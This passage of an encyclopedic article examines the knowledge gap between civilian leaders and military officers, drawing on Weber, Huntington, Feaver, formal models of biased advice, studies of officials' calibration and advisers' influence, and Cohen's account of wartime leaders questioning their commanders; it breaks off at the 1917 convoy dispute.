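# Expertise asymmetry between civilian leaders and military professionals

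## Why civilians oversee officers who know more than they do

Civilian control is the rule that elected leaders and their appointees, not officers, have the final say over the armed forces. It puts politicians, many of whom have never served in the military, in charge of people who have studied war for thirty years. Expertise asymmetry is the gap in knowledge between those with the authority to decide and the specialists who advise them and carry out their decisions. Company directors face the same kind of gap with their engineers, and health ministers with their doctors. The gap is unusually hard to close in military affairs because much of the work is secret and wars, which are the real test, are rare.

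The gap in expertise between civilian leaders and military officers is a topic in the study of civil-military relations, a term that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) uses for all dealings among a country's armed forces, its government and the rest of its society. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the American political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic difficulty as wanting armed forces that are able to do whatever civilians ask but obedient enough to do only what civilians have authorized.

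A coup is the extreme failure of civilian control, and the United States has never had one. Yet almost every defense secretary since the 1940s has taken office believing the military had gained too much influence under the previous secretary, according to a 2021 article by Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn that the National Defense University gives senior officers to read. The concern is whose judgement prevails in ordinary decisions, and on what information.

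### What each side knows

Officers know how long a brigade takes to reach a port, how much fuel it burns on the way and how many of its vehicles will break down. They have studied earlier campaigns and often fought in recent ones. They also know things about their own organization that an outsider could not learn by reading, such as which units are tired or short of trained people. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, distinguishes the military's greater expertise from its greater knowledge of its own activities. Civilians can narrow the gap in expertise by studying, but the gap in information shrinks only if officers report candidly or someone goes and looks.

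Civilians know what the war is for and have a better sense than officers of what losses and expense the public and Congress will accept, what allies will tolerate, and which other problems need the same money and troops. A general may have views on these questions, but a military career gives little practice in answering them. In the roundtable *Civil-Military Relations Now and Tomorrow* (Gventer, Blankshain and colleagues, 2018), the retired major general Paul Eaton doubted that three decades in uniform prepare anyone for the full range of foreign policy.

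Civilian leaders and military officers also weigh risk differently, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) traces to their careers. In business or politics, a person can fail repeatedly, succeed once and end up admired. An officer who wins ten times and then loses may be remembered for the loss, as George Custer is for the 1876 battle that killed him and the men with him. Senior officers therefore tend to be cautious about starting a war, even when they prize boldness in fighting one.

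Timing also causes friction. Feaver and Kohn describe civilians who put off decisions to keep the president's choices open, and officers who press for an early decision because each week of delay leaves less time to prepare. Even when both sides act in good faith, the civilians look evasive to the officers, and when the officers are slow to produce alternatives, the civilians suspect them of dragging their feet.

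Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Strategy concerns how a state uses force to reach its political aims. Operations are the campaigns that connect those aims to the fighting, including which forces go where, in what order and with what supplies. Tactics are how units fight a particular engagement. The attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980 involved all three. President Jimmy Carter's choice to try force after months of negotiation was strategic. Bringing helicopters, transport aircraft and soldiers from several services together at a refueling site in the Iranian desert was operational, and the plan for storming the embassy compound was tactical. The soldiers never used that plan because too many helicopters broke down, and Carter, on his commanders' advice, called off the mission while they were still in the desert.

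Some operational decisions are also political, so civilians cannot confine themselves to strategy and leave the rest to officers. Feaver and Kohn give the example of a civilian adviser who proposes keeping an aircraft carrier and its escorts off a foreign coast indefinitely to strengthen diplomats' bargaining position. Where a ship sails is normally the Navy's business, but here its position is meant to send a message, so the question is political. Yet to decide sensibly, the president needs to hear from the Navy how hard the ships will be to supply and how such a long deployment will affect later naval operations. Feaver and Kohn conclude that civilian leaders decide where the line between civilian and military questions lies, and that they move it as the stakes, the technology and the president's own interests change.

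### Who advises the president and who commands

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, raise forces and pay for them. Under the president, a civilian secretary of defense runs the Department of Defense, which has more than 2.8 million service members and civilians and since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the main bodies around the secretary. The secretary's own office, staffed largely by political appointees and career civil servants, develops policy and helps oversee the forces. Civilian secretaries head the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, which recruit, train and equip troops, but the combatant commanders, the senior field commanders, direct them in war. Seven of these commanders are each responsible for a region of the world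 (or, in one case, space), and four for a function such as transport or cyber operations.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services, a chairman, and a vice chairman. They advise but have no command authority. Orders go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commander. The president may send them through the chairman, who can relay orders but not issue them. The chairman also advises the National Security Council, where the president discusses foreign and military policy with the secretaries of state and defense and other senior officials. As a result, a president usually learns about a war from an officer who does not command the forces fighting it.

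The separation was deliberate. According to a second Congressional Research Service primer, the Second World War convinced President Harry Truman and others that the services had to work together more closely, but many feared that a unified military would grow too powerful for civilians to control. They compromised on a committee of chiefs with no power of command. This arrangement left it unclear whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge of an operation, and critics blamed that confusion for the failed rescue in Iran and for failures in the 1983 deployment of Marines to Beirut, Lebanon.

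General David Jones, who was chairman during the rescue attempt, campaigned for a stronger chairman over the objections of several service chiefs. The resulting Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 took the service chiefs out of the chain of command and made the chairman the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense, a role the chiefs had previously held as a group. Eliason (2026), in *Executive Summary*, an editorial for the act's fortieth anniversary, doubts that it would have passed without Jones.

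Congress saw the danger of relying on one adviser. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024) section, a chief who disagrees with the chairman may submit a dissent, and the chairman must present it alongside his own advice. This protection works only if a chief submits one. Apart from formal dissents, the chairman reports the range of military opinion only "as he considers appropriate". Until 2016 the law also required the other chiefs to give advice whenever the president or the secretary asked for it. Congress replaced that requirement with permission to offer advice after informing the secretary and the chairman. A president with a single principal adviser knows whom to question and whom to hold responsible, but has to make more effort to find out what the other chiefs think.

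Civilian oversight depends as much on who holds the offices as on the law. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the Army and the Navy both had acting secretaries, and that the Army's vice chief of staff was doing the chief's job. The law may also change again, since some reformers want to return authority to the service chiefs, which would revise the arrangement made in 1986.

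### Weber's dilettante and Huntington's bargain

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, described the general problem in *Bureaucracy*. He wrote that a political master is always "a dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He thought this was true whether the master was a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or a people with the power of referendum. In his account, officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and they resist a parliament's attempts to gain its own expertise because a poorly informed parliament is weak.

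Weber argued that more formal power does not by itself make up for a ruler's lack of knowledge, and that an absolute monarch is in some ways worse off than a constitutional one. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. A constitutional king can control his experts better because others criticize them in public, whereas an autocrat hears only what his officials tell him.

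Weber did not think rulers were helpless against expert officials. Experts can be indispensable without being in charge, as slaves were in slave economies. A ruler can replace an uncooperative official with one of the many people who want the job. He can also have specialists argue in front of him in a council, so that he "keeps one expert in check by others" and forms his own view. Weber made one exception to officials' superior knowledge. Private businesses know their own field better than the state does because their mistakes cost them money, and they can keep their secrets more safely than a government office can.

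Weber wrote about officials in general and left open how much power they would end up with. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed an answer for soldiers in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). As Blankshain summarizes it, Huntington regarded officers as a profession like medicine or law, with a specialized skill (managing violence), a duty to the society they protect, and the right to set their own standards of entry and conduct. He described a bargain, which he called objective control, in which civilians decide policy and leave officers wide freedom over operations and tactics, and in return officers stay out of politics and obey. Under this bargain, an officer should speak up for the needs of defense and explain what each course of action would involve. Once civilians have decided, he must carry out the decision, even one that "runs violently counter to his military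 judgment".

If the bargain works, much of Weber's problem goes away. The civilian need not match the general's knowledge, because the general does not want to use it to get his way in politics. Independence strengthens officers' professional pride, which keeps them loyal. American military schools still teach this view as the "normal theory", the historian Eliot Cohen's name for it, though Cohen himself rejects the view. One journalist explained it to Feaver and Kohn from the officers' side: "Civilians tell us where they want to go but leave the driving to us."

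Officers have accepted Huntington's bargain, but civilian leaders have not. According to Feaver and Kohn, few civilian leaders have given the theory any thought, and most behave as though no fixed boundary existed between political and military decisions. When a White House aide asks detailed questions about an operation, officers trained on Huntington are apt to see meddling, while the aide thinks he is doing his job. The carrier example suggests that the aide often has the better case. Huntington's bargain needs a stable boundary, but many of the decisions that matter most to a president are both political and military.

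### The right to be wrong

Feaver started from a less trusting premise. He borrowed a model from economics in which a principal hires an agent, as a homeowner hires a builder, and the agent knows more about the work and may want to do it differently. Civilians and officers both want the country to be safe, but they can disagree about how, and officers are better placed to see what is going on. Blankshain reports that Feaver concluded professional ethics alone will not solve this problem, so civilians have to monitor what the military does and punish misconduct.

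Feaver argues that civilians should prevail when they disagree with officers who know more, because voters can choose and remove politicians but not generals. An officer who blocks a foolish but lawful policy takes the decision away from the only people accountable to the public for it. In Feaver's phrase, civilians have a "right to be wrong", though many Americans would rather see a president follow the generals.

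In a 2022 open letter, *To Support and Defend*, eight former defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs wrote that civilian leaders have the right to pursue a policy even when others warn that it is a mistake, and that officers must carry out legal orders whose wisdom they doubt. They added that civilians should give officers ample opportunity to express those doubts and must take responsibility for what follows. The National Defense University uses the letter in teaching.

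The obvious objection is that other people suffer for the mistake. A president who misjudges a war may lose an election, while soldiers and foreign civilians lose their lives. Feaver argues that, despite this harm, it would be worse for officers to choose which elected leaders to obey, and for a lawful order that seems right. But civilians' right to decide is no reason for them to decide in ignorance. Feaver and Kohn say that the right to be wrong includes a right to hear workable versions of the course the president prefers, if only to learn how bad it is. An adviser who leaves out such a course interferes with the decision as much as one who disobeys.

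Obedience is therefore a weak test of civilian control. In the recorded discussion *Civ-Mil Relations* (Voss, Schake and colleagues, 2025), the defense scholar Kori Schake proposed two tests: whether the president can fire any officer, and whether the military will carry out policies it advises against. She judged that the United States passed both, since by December 2025 the president had dismissed about 18 senior generals and all had left quietly. But a government could pass both tests and still go to war with false beliefs about its own army.

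Civilian oversight can fail when a leader accepts a specialist's recommendation without testing it, or despite private doubts. Civilians then formally keep the final say, but officers make the choice, and nobody with a view of the political aims has examined the plan. Oversight can also fail when a leader overrules officers without understanding the reasons for their objection. The leader has the right to do this, and the decision may turn out well, but the country has paid for expert knowledge and not used it.

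Guarding against the first failure can cause the second. The political scientist Risa Brooks, whose work Blankshain reviews, expects governments to assess strategy best when civilians are clearly in charge and want largely the same things as their officers. When the two disagree, dominant civilians tend to tighten their oversight. This gets them compliance and some of the information they lacked, but it also limits discussion and narrows the range of people they hear from.

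## How much of an adviser's knowledge reaches the person deciding

Suppose a general knows how many troops a mission needs and the president does not. Both want it to succeed, but the general wants a somewhat larger force than the president would choose with the same knowledge, because the general will answer for a defeat and the president has to find the troops. The president knows this and discounts the general's number, so the general, expecting the discount, asks for more. Economists have worked out how much information gets through in such an exchange, and political scientists have since measured how often officials' judgements are right and examined what advisers told presidents.

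### The cost of a small disagreement

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice from an informed but biased expert. In its simplest version, the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the leader cannot check it. The leader then chooses an action, which is also a number. The leader wants the action to match the true number and loses the square of any gap. The adviser wants the action to exceed the true number by b, the bias, and loses the square of any gap from that higher target. Both know b.

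Suppose the scale runs from no troops to 100,000 and b is 0.05, so that the general always wants 5,000 more than the president would. If the president believed exact figures, a general who knew that the mission needed 40,000 would ask for 45,000. The president would learn to subtract 5,000, the general would then ask for 50,000, and the figure would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can credibly communicate only rough categories. The adviser can send at most N distinguishable messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the general can send at most three.

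The cut points are about 0.133 and 0.467, so the general can credibly say that the mission needs fewer than 13,300 troops, between 13,300 and 46,700, or more than 46,700. The president then sends the midpoint of that range, which is 6,700, 30,000 or 73,300. A general who knows that the right number is 40,000 would like 45,000. He reports honestly because the president then sends 30,000, which is 15,000 fewer than he wants, whereas exaggerating would get him 73,300, which is 28,300 more than he wants. The upper boundary is at 46,700 because a general who knows that the mission needs that many wants 51,700, which is halfway between 30,000 and 73,300.

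Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 20,000 troops. A general who is known to ask for too much can therefore be fairly precise about a small need but only vague about a large one.

The president's average loss with three messages is about 0.016, a typical error of 12,600 troops. With no advice, the president would send 50,000 every time and lose 0.083 on average, a typical error of 28,900. Three crude messages therefore remove about four-fifths of the loss. The president's distrust also hurts the general, whose average loss is about 0.018. That loss would be only 0.0025 if he could prove the true figure, for instance by letting the president inspect his working, and the president acted on it.

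### Letting the general decide

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares listening to an expert with handing over the decision. A general who decides for himself always sends 5,000 too many troops, and the president's loss is the square of the general's bias, b², or 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of the loss when the president listens and then decides. Handing over the decision remains better for the president unless the bias is large.

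| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | President's loss after listening | President's loss if the general decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this version of the model, the president does better by delegating than by listening whenever the general can convey any information. Once b reaches 0.25, the general can convey none, but delegating still beats guessing until b is about 0.29. Dessein also found that a leader who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, because the expert adjusts proposals to get them accepted.

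If officers want nearly what the president wants, the president loses more by second-guessing them than by accepting a slightly oversized force. This is the best formal case for deference, and it supports Huntington's bargain, but it depends on several assumptions that rarely hold in a war.

Letting the general choose the size of the force works only if the president can promise not to interfere. A president who sees the general choose 45,000 troops can work out that the mission needs 40,000 and cut the force. If the general expects this, he will pad the number, and delegating the choice will not have solved the problem. Under civilian control the president can always take the decision back, so no such promise is fully believable.

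The model also assumes that only the adviser has useful knowledge. But the right number of troops may depend partly on something only the president knows, such as what an ally will tolerate. A president who delegates the decision loses the chance to adjust for this after hearing the general's advice. With b at 0.05, delegation stops being the better choice once the president's private knowledge typically moves the right number by more than about 11,600 troops. When a question has little political content, the president should probably let the general choose the number. If politics could change the number by tens of thousands, the same arithmetic implies that the president should decide.

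A real general does not know the true number either. If his estimate is typically off by 20,000 troops, the error adds 0.04 to the loss, whether he or the president decides. That is about three times the 0.013 by which delegating reduces the president's loss, so finding the general's mistakes matters more than settling who makes the final decision.

Checking the general's figure changes the result most. If the president could verify it completely, the loss would fall to zero, so checking is better than delegating whenever it is less of a burden than keeping 5,000 surplus troops. Partial checks also help. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzed an adviser who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. If the listener assumes that anything omitted is unwelcome, the adviser discloses everything, because silence would look worse than the truth. This works only if the listener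 knows what evidence the adviser has, and a civilian new to the Pentagon often does not.

The president can also consult a second adviser. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model a leader who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. The leader gains nothing from hearing the second expert if both lean the same way, but always gains if they lean in opposite directions. In the latter case, the leader may learn everything if the experts can answer each other. This result makes precise Weber's advice to play specialists off against each other in a council. It also gives a reason to doubt that a president learns much from polling several officers who all want a larger force.

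### How a novice can choose between experts

Leaders in these models know how each adviser is biased and draw the right conclusions from what they hear. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a more ordinary case, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge the substance of their claims. Goldman asked what evidence the novice could reasonably use to decide whom to believe.

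A president who cannot judge a claim about air defenses can still watch two officers argue about it and notice that one keeps answering the other's objections but gets no answers to his own. Goldman thought this was some evidence of who knew more, though he warned that a quick, smooth reply may come from practice at debating. A president can also check whether an adviser has a stake in the answer. The president does not need to understand submarines to see that the Navy's budget depends on a recommendation to buy them.

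Agreement among experts is useful to a civilian leader only to the extent that they reached it through some judgement of their own. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own testimony if they would repeat whatever he said. Likewise, ten staff officers who adopt their commander's estimate give the leader only one opinion. Credentials have a similar weakness in the armed forces, because the officers who award promotions usually share the training and assumptions of those they promote.

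Goldman thought track records were the most promising way for novices to judge experts. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse occurs. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good grounds for trusting the astronomer on matters that only another astronomer could check. Generals make fewer predictions that a president can test this way. A commander may plan only one major campaign in a career, and a sound plan can fail through bad luck. But officials make many smaller judgements, which someone could record and score.

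### How often confident officials are right

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports the largest published attempt to score such judgements. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. They were studying at four institutions for national security staff, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Nearly three-quarters were serving military personnel and the rest were civilians. In most classes more than nine in ten took part. Each official read thirty to forty statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Together they made 63,130 judgements.

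Friedman compared the estimates with the facts to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the judgements prove true. If a well-calibrated person gives many statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about nine in ten of them will be. When these officials said 90 percent, the statement was true only 57 percent of the time, and when they said 10 percent, it was true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

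He also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers "50 percent" to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent did worse than if they had answered "50 percent" every time. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. If they had made every judgement with less confidence, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

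Officials were also too ready to agree with whatever statement Friedman put to them. He asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 percent, but across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110 percent. A president who asks only how likely a plan is to succeed may therefore hear a more hopeful answer than one who also asks how likely it is to fail.

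Military and civilian officials did about equally badly, so an officer's confidence deserves no more trust than a diplomat's on questions like these. But the questions covered world affairs in general. A logistics officer may be much better calibrated about how long a brigade takes to reach a port, because he has had many chances to learn. The officials also answered quickly and alone, whereas a formal assessment goes through weeks of review. Earlier studies of finished intelligence work gave mixed results, and one study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East found that the analysts were too cautious. Friedman suggests that review inside an organization may correct people's first instincts, and sometimes overcorrect them.

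The officials did no better when they answered in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Vaguer phrases, such as the "fair chance" that the Joint Chiefs' staff gave the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, are hard to score.

Friedman also tested whether officials could improve. He randomly chose 689 of them to spend about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier classes had been. They averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it. Because the assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that the reading caused the improvement. The improvement was modest, though. Readers still scored worse on average than someone answering "50 percent" throughout, and Friedman did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

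### What advisers tell presidents

Well-calibrated advisers are of little use if they never speak or all speak about the same thing. Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers University, examined what advisers told presidents from Eisenhower to Carter on 61 occasions when the president considered using force. He split declassified memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended into 5,404 contributions by 176 speakers. He and an assistant labeled 475 passages by hand, by whether they dealt with an adversary's military strength or with its politics, including its leaders' domestic support and its willingness to keep fighting. A program trained on those passages labeled the rest, and its labels matched the human ones 88 percent of the time in tests. To measure uncertainty, Schub counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

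An adviser's department predicted both what he talked about and how sure he sounded. State Department officials spoke more about politics than officials from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs did, and they used about 12 percent more words expressing uncertainty than other advisers. When each group spoke about its own specialty, the gap was 38 percent. Before the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island, while a senior State Department official warned that nobody yet knew the loyalties of Dominican troops outside the capital.

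An adviser's department did not predict how warlike the advice was. Civilians at the Defense Department took the more aggressive position in 30 percent of the crises and State Department officials did so in 25 percent, with no real difference in the others. A president who leaves the diplomats out therefore loses information about the enemy's politics, and cannot assume they would have argued for peace. Schub compared only civilians on this point, so his figures do not show whether generals are more or less eager to fight than diplomats.

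Schub compared departments within the same crisis, so he could rule out that diplomats sound less certain only because they deal with less clear crises. He could not assign people to departments at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who chooses diplomacy, and he found modest signs of this. Word counts also can't show who was right, because an official who says "possibly" in every sentence may be well calibrated or may only be trying to avoid blame.

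Schub (2025), in *Wars of Ignorance*, developed these findings into an argument about how wars begin, using cases that include the Bay of Pigs, Laos and the Iraq War. He argues that leaders regularly silence advisers from the diplomatic service, and that this leads to misplaced certainty about how a war will unfold because nobody points out what the leaders do not know. The cause could also run the other way, since a leader who has already decided on war has a reason to stop inviting people who raise difficulties. Separating the two explanations requires evidence of what the leader believed before excluding the diplomats.

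Advisers' personal outlooks do affect decisions, even if their departments do not determine those outlooks. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) assembled records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with 1,134 speakers. They used surveys of Cold War foreign policy elites to estimate how hawkishness, or readiness to see force as useful and appropriate, varied with traits such as party, education and military service. They then gave each adviser the score expected of someone with the same background. This method keeps the scores independent of the advice being studied, but it will misjudge advisers whose views differ from those of people with similar backgrounds.

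An adviser at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was at least 72 percent more likely to recommend force or confrontation than one at the 20th percentile. Jost and colleagues also measured how hawkish each discussion was by weighting advisers' scores by how often they spoke. The expected number of confrontational decisions rose from about 0.13 per meeting for the most dovish discussion to 0.41 for the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, but this is weak evidence because the data cover only eight presidents.

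Presidents who already favor force may choose hawkish advisers, so Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration, accounting for the topics discussed. They found that hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which would be odd if presidents simply appointed people like themselves. They also found that the United States entered more military disputes in months when its most senior officials, who hold their posts whatever the crisis, were more hawkish. These checks make it harder to treat advisers as a mere reflection of the president, but a president may still have listened to hawks in a given month because events had already pushed him toward force.

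In Crawford and Sobel's model, the leader knows each adviser's bias and allows for it, so a hawkish adviser makes decisions less accurate but not more hawkish on average. If advisers do cause the difference, presidents are not behaving like that leader. They may have discounted hawkish advice too little, or they may have been unsure what they wanted, in which case the hawks were persuading them about aims as well as facts.

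In a sample of 270 meetings, about one in three of the presidents' contributions sought information or opinions, and 64 percent of the meetings included some open disagreement. The first figure does not separate requests for a briefing from questions that expose a bad assumption.

### Experienced leaders and the organizations around them

Elizabeth Saunders argued in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that experienced advisers cannot make up for a leader's inexperience, because an inexperienced leader is worse at monitoring them. Advisers who do not expect close questioning have less reason to examine their own assumptions, and their experience can make them overconfident. Saunders compared George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, who each went to war with Iraq and shared several senior advisers, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell. The elder Bush had been a diplomat, director of the CIA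 and vice president, while his son had been governor of Texas.

Some of the same advisers served in both wars, which makes this a better comparison than most, but the wars differed in other ways. The father set out to expel Iraq's army from Kuwait in 1991, while the son set out to overthrow Iraq's government in 2003, after the attacks of September 11 had changed what Americans would support. Jost and colleagues tested one implication of Saunders's work on their larger set of meetings and found that hawkish advisers moved experienced presidents as much as inexperienced ones. This is evidence against the idea that experience protects a president from the influence of an adviser's general outlook, but it doesn't show whether experienced presidents are better at catching a faulty plan, which was closer to Saunders's main concern.

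Rules about who attends meetings and who sees whose reports can partly make up for a leader's inexperience. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War*, describes how Jost classified the ways leaders in 152 countries organized their national security advice between 1946 and 2015. In what he calls integrated institutions, diplomats, defense officials and intelligence officers all reach the leader and can check one another's claims. In siloed institutions, they report separately and cannot check one another's claims. Fragmented institutions keep them out of the leader's decisions.

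By Jost's count, states fell short of their aims in more than half of the international crises they started after the Second World War. States with integrated institutions were less likely to start a crisis that ended this way, and the type of institution predicted performance better than whether the country was a democracy. Pakistan had a siloed system in 1999, when its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved a military operation in the Kargil heights of Kashmir. Pakistani diplomats had reason to think that other governments would not tolerate the operation, but Sharif had no arrangement for making the officers defend their plan against the diplomats' objections.

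Leaders choose these arrangements, which makes it harder to show what the arrangements cause. Mastro explains that well-informed officials who talk to each other can embarrass a leader or help to remove one, so leaders who fear their own officials tend to keep them apart. If such a leader blunders into a war, the fear may be as much a cause as the lack of information. Jost's case studies help by comparing crises in the same country under different arrangements. India went to war with China in 1962 after Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru pushed defense advisers aside, and it handled a confrontation with Pakistan in 2001 and 2002 better after it set up a National Security Council. But the two crises were forty years apart, and much else in India had changed.

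Mastro mainly objects that Jost gives officials too much credit. Officials often lack good information, and different departments read the same evidence differently, so bringing them together cannot supply information that none of them has. Leaders may also misuse accurate advice. Mastro cites the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that leaders judging an adversary's intentions rely heavily on personal impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence organizations concentrate on what their specialists can measure, usually military capabilities. A leader and an intelligence chief with the same reports can therefore reach different conclusions about what an adversary will do.

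## Questioning commanders about operations: the unequal dialogue

In economists' models of advice, a president gains more by checking a general's figures than by delegating the decision or just listening. The historian Eliot Cohen reached a similar conclusion in *Supreme Command* (Cohen, 2003), which examines four democratic leaders who won major wars: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. All four questioned their commanders about aims and also about operations and tactics, which the normal theory treats as meddling. Cohen thinks they won because they did so. In their method, which he calls the unequal dialogue, leader and commander argue frankly and continually, and the leader keeps final authority.

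### Why a general is not like a surgeon

Supporters of the normal theory compare an officer to a surgeon, a comparison that Cohen thinks fails for several reasons. In the comparison, a patient decides whether to have an operation and who should perform it, but would be foolish to choose the scalpel.

Military choices that look technical can have large political effects. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied air commanders disagreed about whether to cut the roads and railways near the beaches or wreck the whole French rail network. Bombing on this scale was bound to kill French civilians, so Churchill intervened (Cohen, 2014). He insisted that the number of deaths stay below 10,000, and throughout May officers reported how many civilians had died and how far the total was from the limit.

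Officers also disagree with one another, so a leader who wants to defer to them still has to choose which ones. In a 2002 interview with PBS NewsHour, Cohen gave the example of "Window", the British code name for material that aircraft dropped to confuse enemy radar. The Royal Air Force's bomber commanders wanted to use it over Germany to reduce their losses. The officers defending Britain did not, because the Germans would learn that it worked and use it in raids on British cities. The air force could not settle the question, so the decision went to the prime minister.

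Few generals have directed a major war before, whereas a surgeon may perform the same operation hundreds of times. In a review also titled *Supreme Command*, the naval officer Jan van Tol (2003) reports Cohen's view that a general is as much a "novice in making the great decisions of war" as a politician is. Officers who earned promotion in peacetime may be poor wartime commanders. Because politicians are novices too, generals' inexperience is a better reason to question generals than to take over their work.

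Finally, military hierarchies tend to suppress bad news. Churchill, whom van Tol quotes, thought that staff officers habitually subordinated their opinions to those of their superiors. A major who doubts a plan may tell a colonel, who has his own reasons for softening the doubt before it reaches a general. By the time the plan reaches the prime minister, the whole staff may appear to agree with it. One way for the prime minister to uncover these doubts is to ask what the plan assumes.

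Cohen agrees with Churchill that a politician who dictates military action is nearly always foolish, but that "it is always right to probe". Probing means questioning a specialist about assumptions, evidence and methods without dictating the answer.

### From the first question to a new commander

Civilian leaders can start by questioning a plan's assumptions and the numbers behind them. In January 1941, when Britain expected a German invasion, General Alan Brooke's home forces held an exercise called Victor. The planners assumed that the Germans had landed five divisions on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition and had them all fighting within 48 hours. *Military Commanders Part 2* (Cohen, 2016) describes how Churchill asked to see the details of "this remarkable feat", including how many ships had carried the divisions, what losses they had suffered and how many fighters had protected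 them. He also asked the same officers to plan a British landing of the same size in France, at the same distance and against a stronger navy. Planners who thought such a landing was possible for the Germans should have been able to explain how British forces could do it.

Brooke replied that the exercise had assumed German losses of 10 percent during the crossing and 5 to 10 percent on landing, and that the invaders would live on captured food and fuel. Churchill asked why the Germans would capture so much fuel, and never got an answer. He also asked why the Germans had flown 1,500 fighter sorties in the last two days against Britain's 432, although they had farther to fly.

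The exercise mattered because the chiefs of staff were debating whether Britain could spare tanks for the Middle East. Sir John Dill, the head of the army, thought the risk of invasion was too high. Churchill disagreed, and a convoy delivered about 250 tanks with the loss of one ship. Brooke's failure to explain the captured fuel suggests that the exercise had made the Germans look too strong. The convoy's safe arrival is weaker evidence because it does not prove that Churchill had judged the risk of invasion correctly.

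A leader can also ask someone outside the chain of command who has different records and no stake in the answer, or go and look in person. Clemenceau, who became France's premier in November 1917, visited the front so often that he dismayed the high command, and he reviewed the choice of generals down to division level. His two leading commanders disagreed about how to meet a German attack. Philippe Pétain wanted to hold the front trenches thinly and keep reserves behind them, while Ferdinand Foch was reluctant to give up ground. In May 1918 a general packed his front line against Pétain's instructions, and the Germans broke through with disastrous results. Clemenceau went to the front to question his commanders, and the general soon lost his post. Clemenceau kept both Foch and Pétain and defended them in parliament.

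If questioning shows that a commander is not up to the job, the leader has to find another. Cohen considers this the hardest part of the leader's job, because a general who did well at one level may fail at the next, officers protect each other, and the public grows attached to famous commanders. Lincoln tried several generals before giving Ulysses S. Grant command of all the Union armies in 1864, and he kept watching Grant afterward. That August, Grant ordered an army to pursue a Confederate force in Virginia until it was destroyed. Lincoln approved, but warned him that nobody in Washington would carry out the order unless Grant would watch it "every day and hour and force it" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). Churchill eventually replaced Dill with Brooke, who had stood up to him over the Victor exercise.

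Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, overruled his commanders as well as questioning them. During the 1948 war he argued furiously with Yigal Yadin, a young archaeologist who was in effect the army's chief of staff. Ben-Gurion was right that Israel had to keep open the road from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem, and in May he ordered an attack on Latrun, the fort that blocked it, over Yadin's objections. Yadin had the better case about the attack. It failed with heavy losses, and the Israelis reached the city by building a road around the fort.

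### The convoy dispute of 1917

In early 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. One possible defense was the convoy, a group of merchant ships escorted by warships. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, preferred ships to sail alone along patrolled routes. Newbolt's official history, *Naval Operations* (1931), reconstructs the argument from government minutes.

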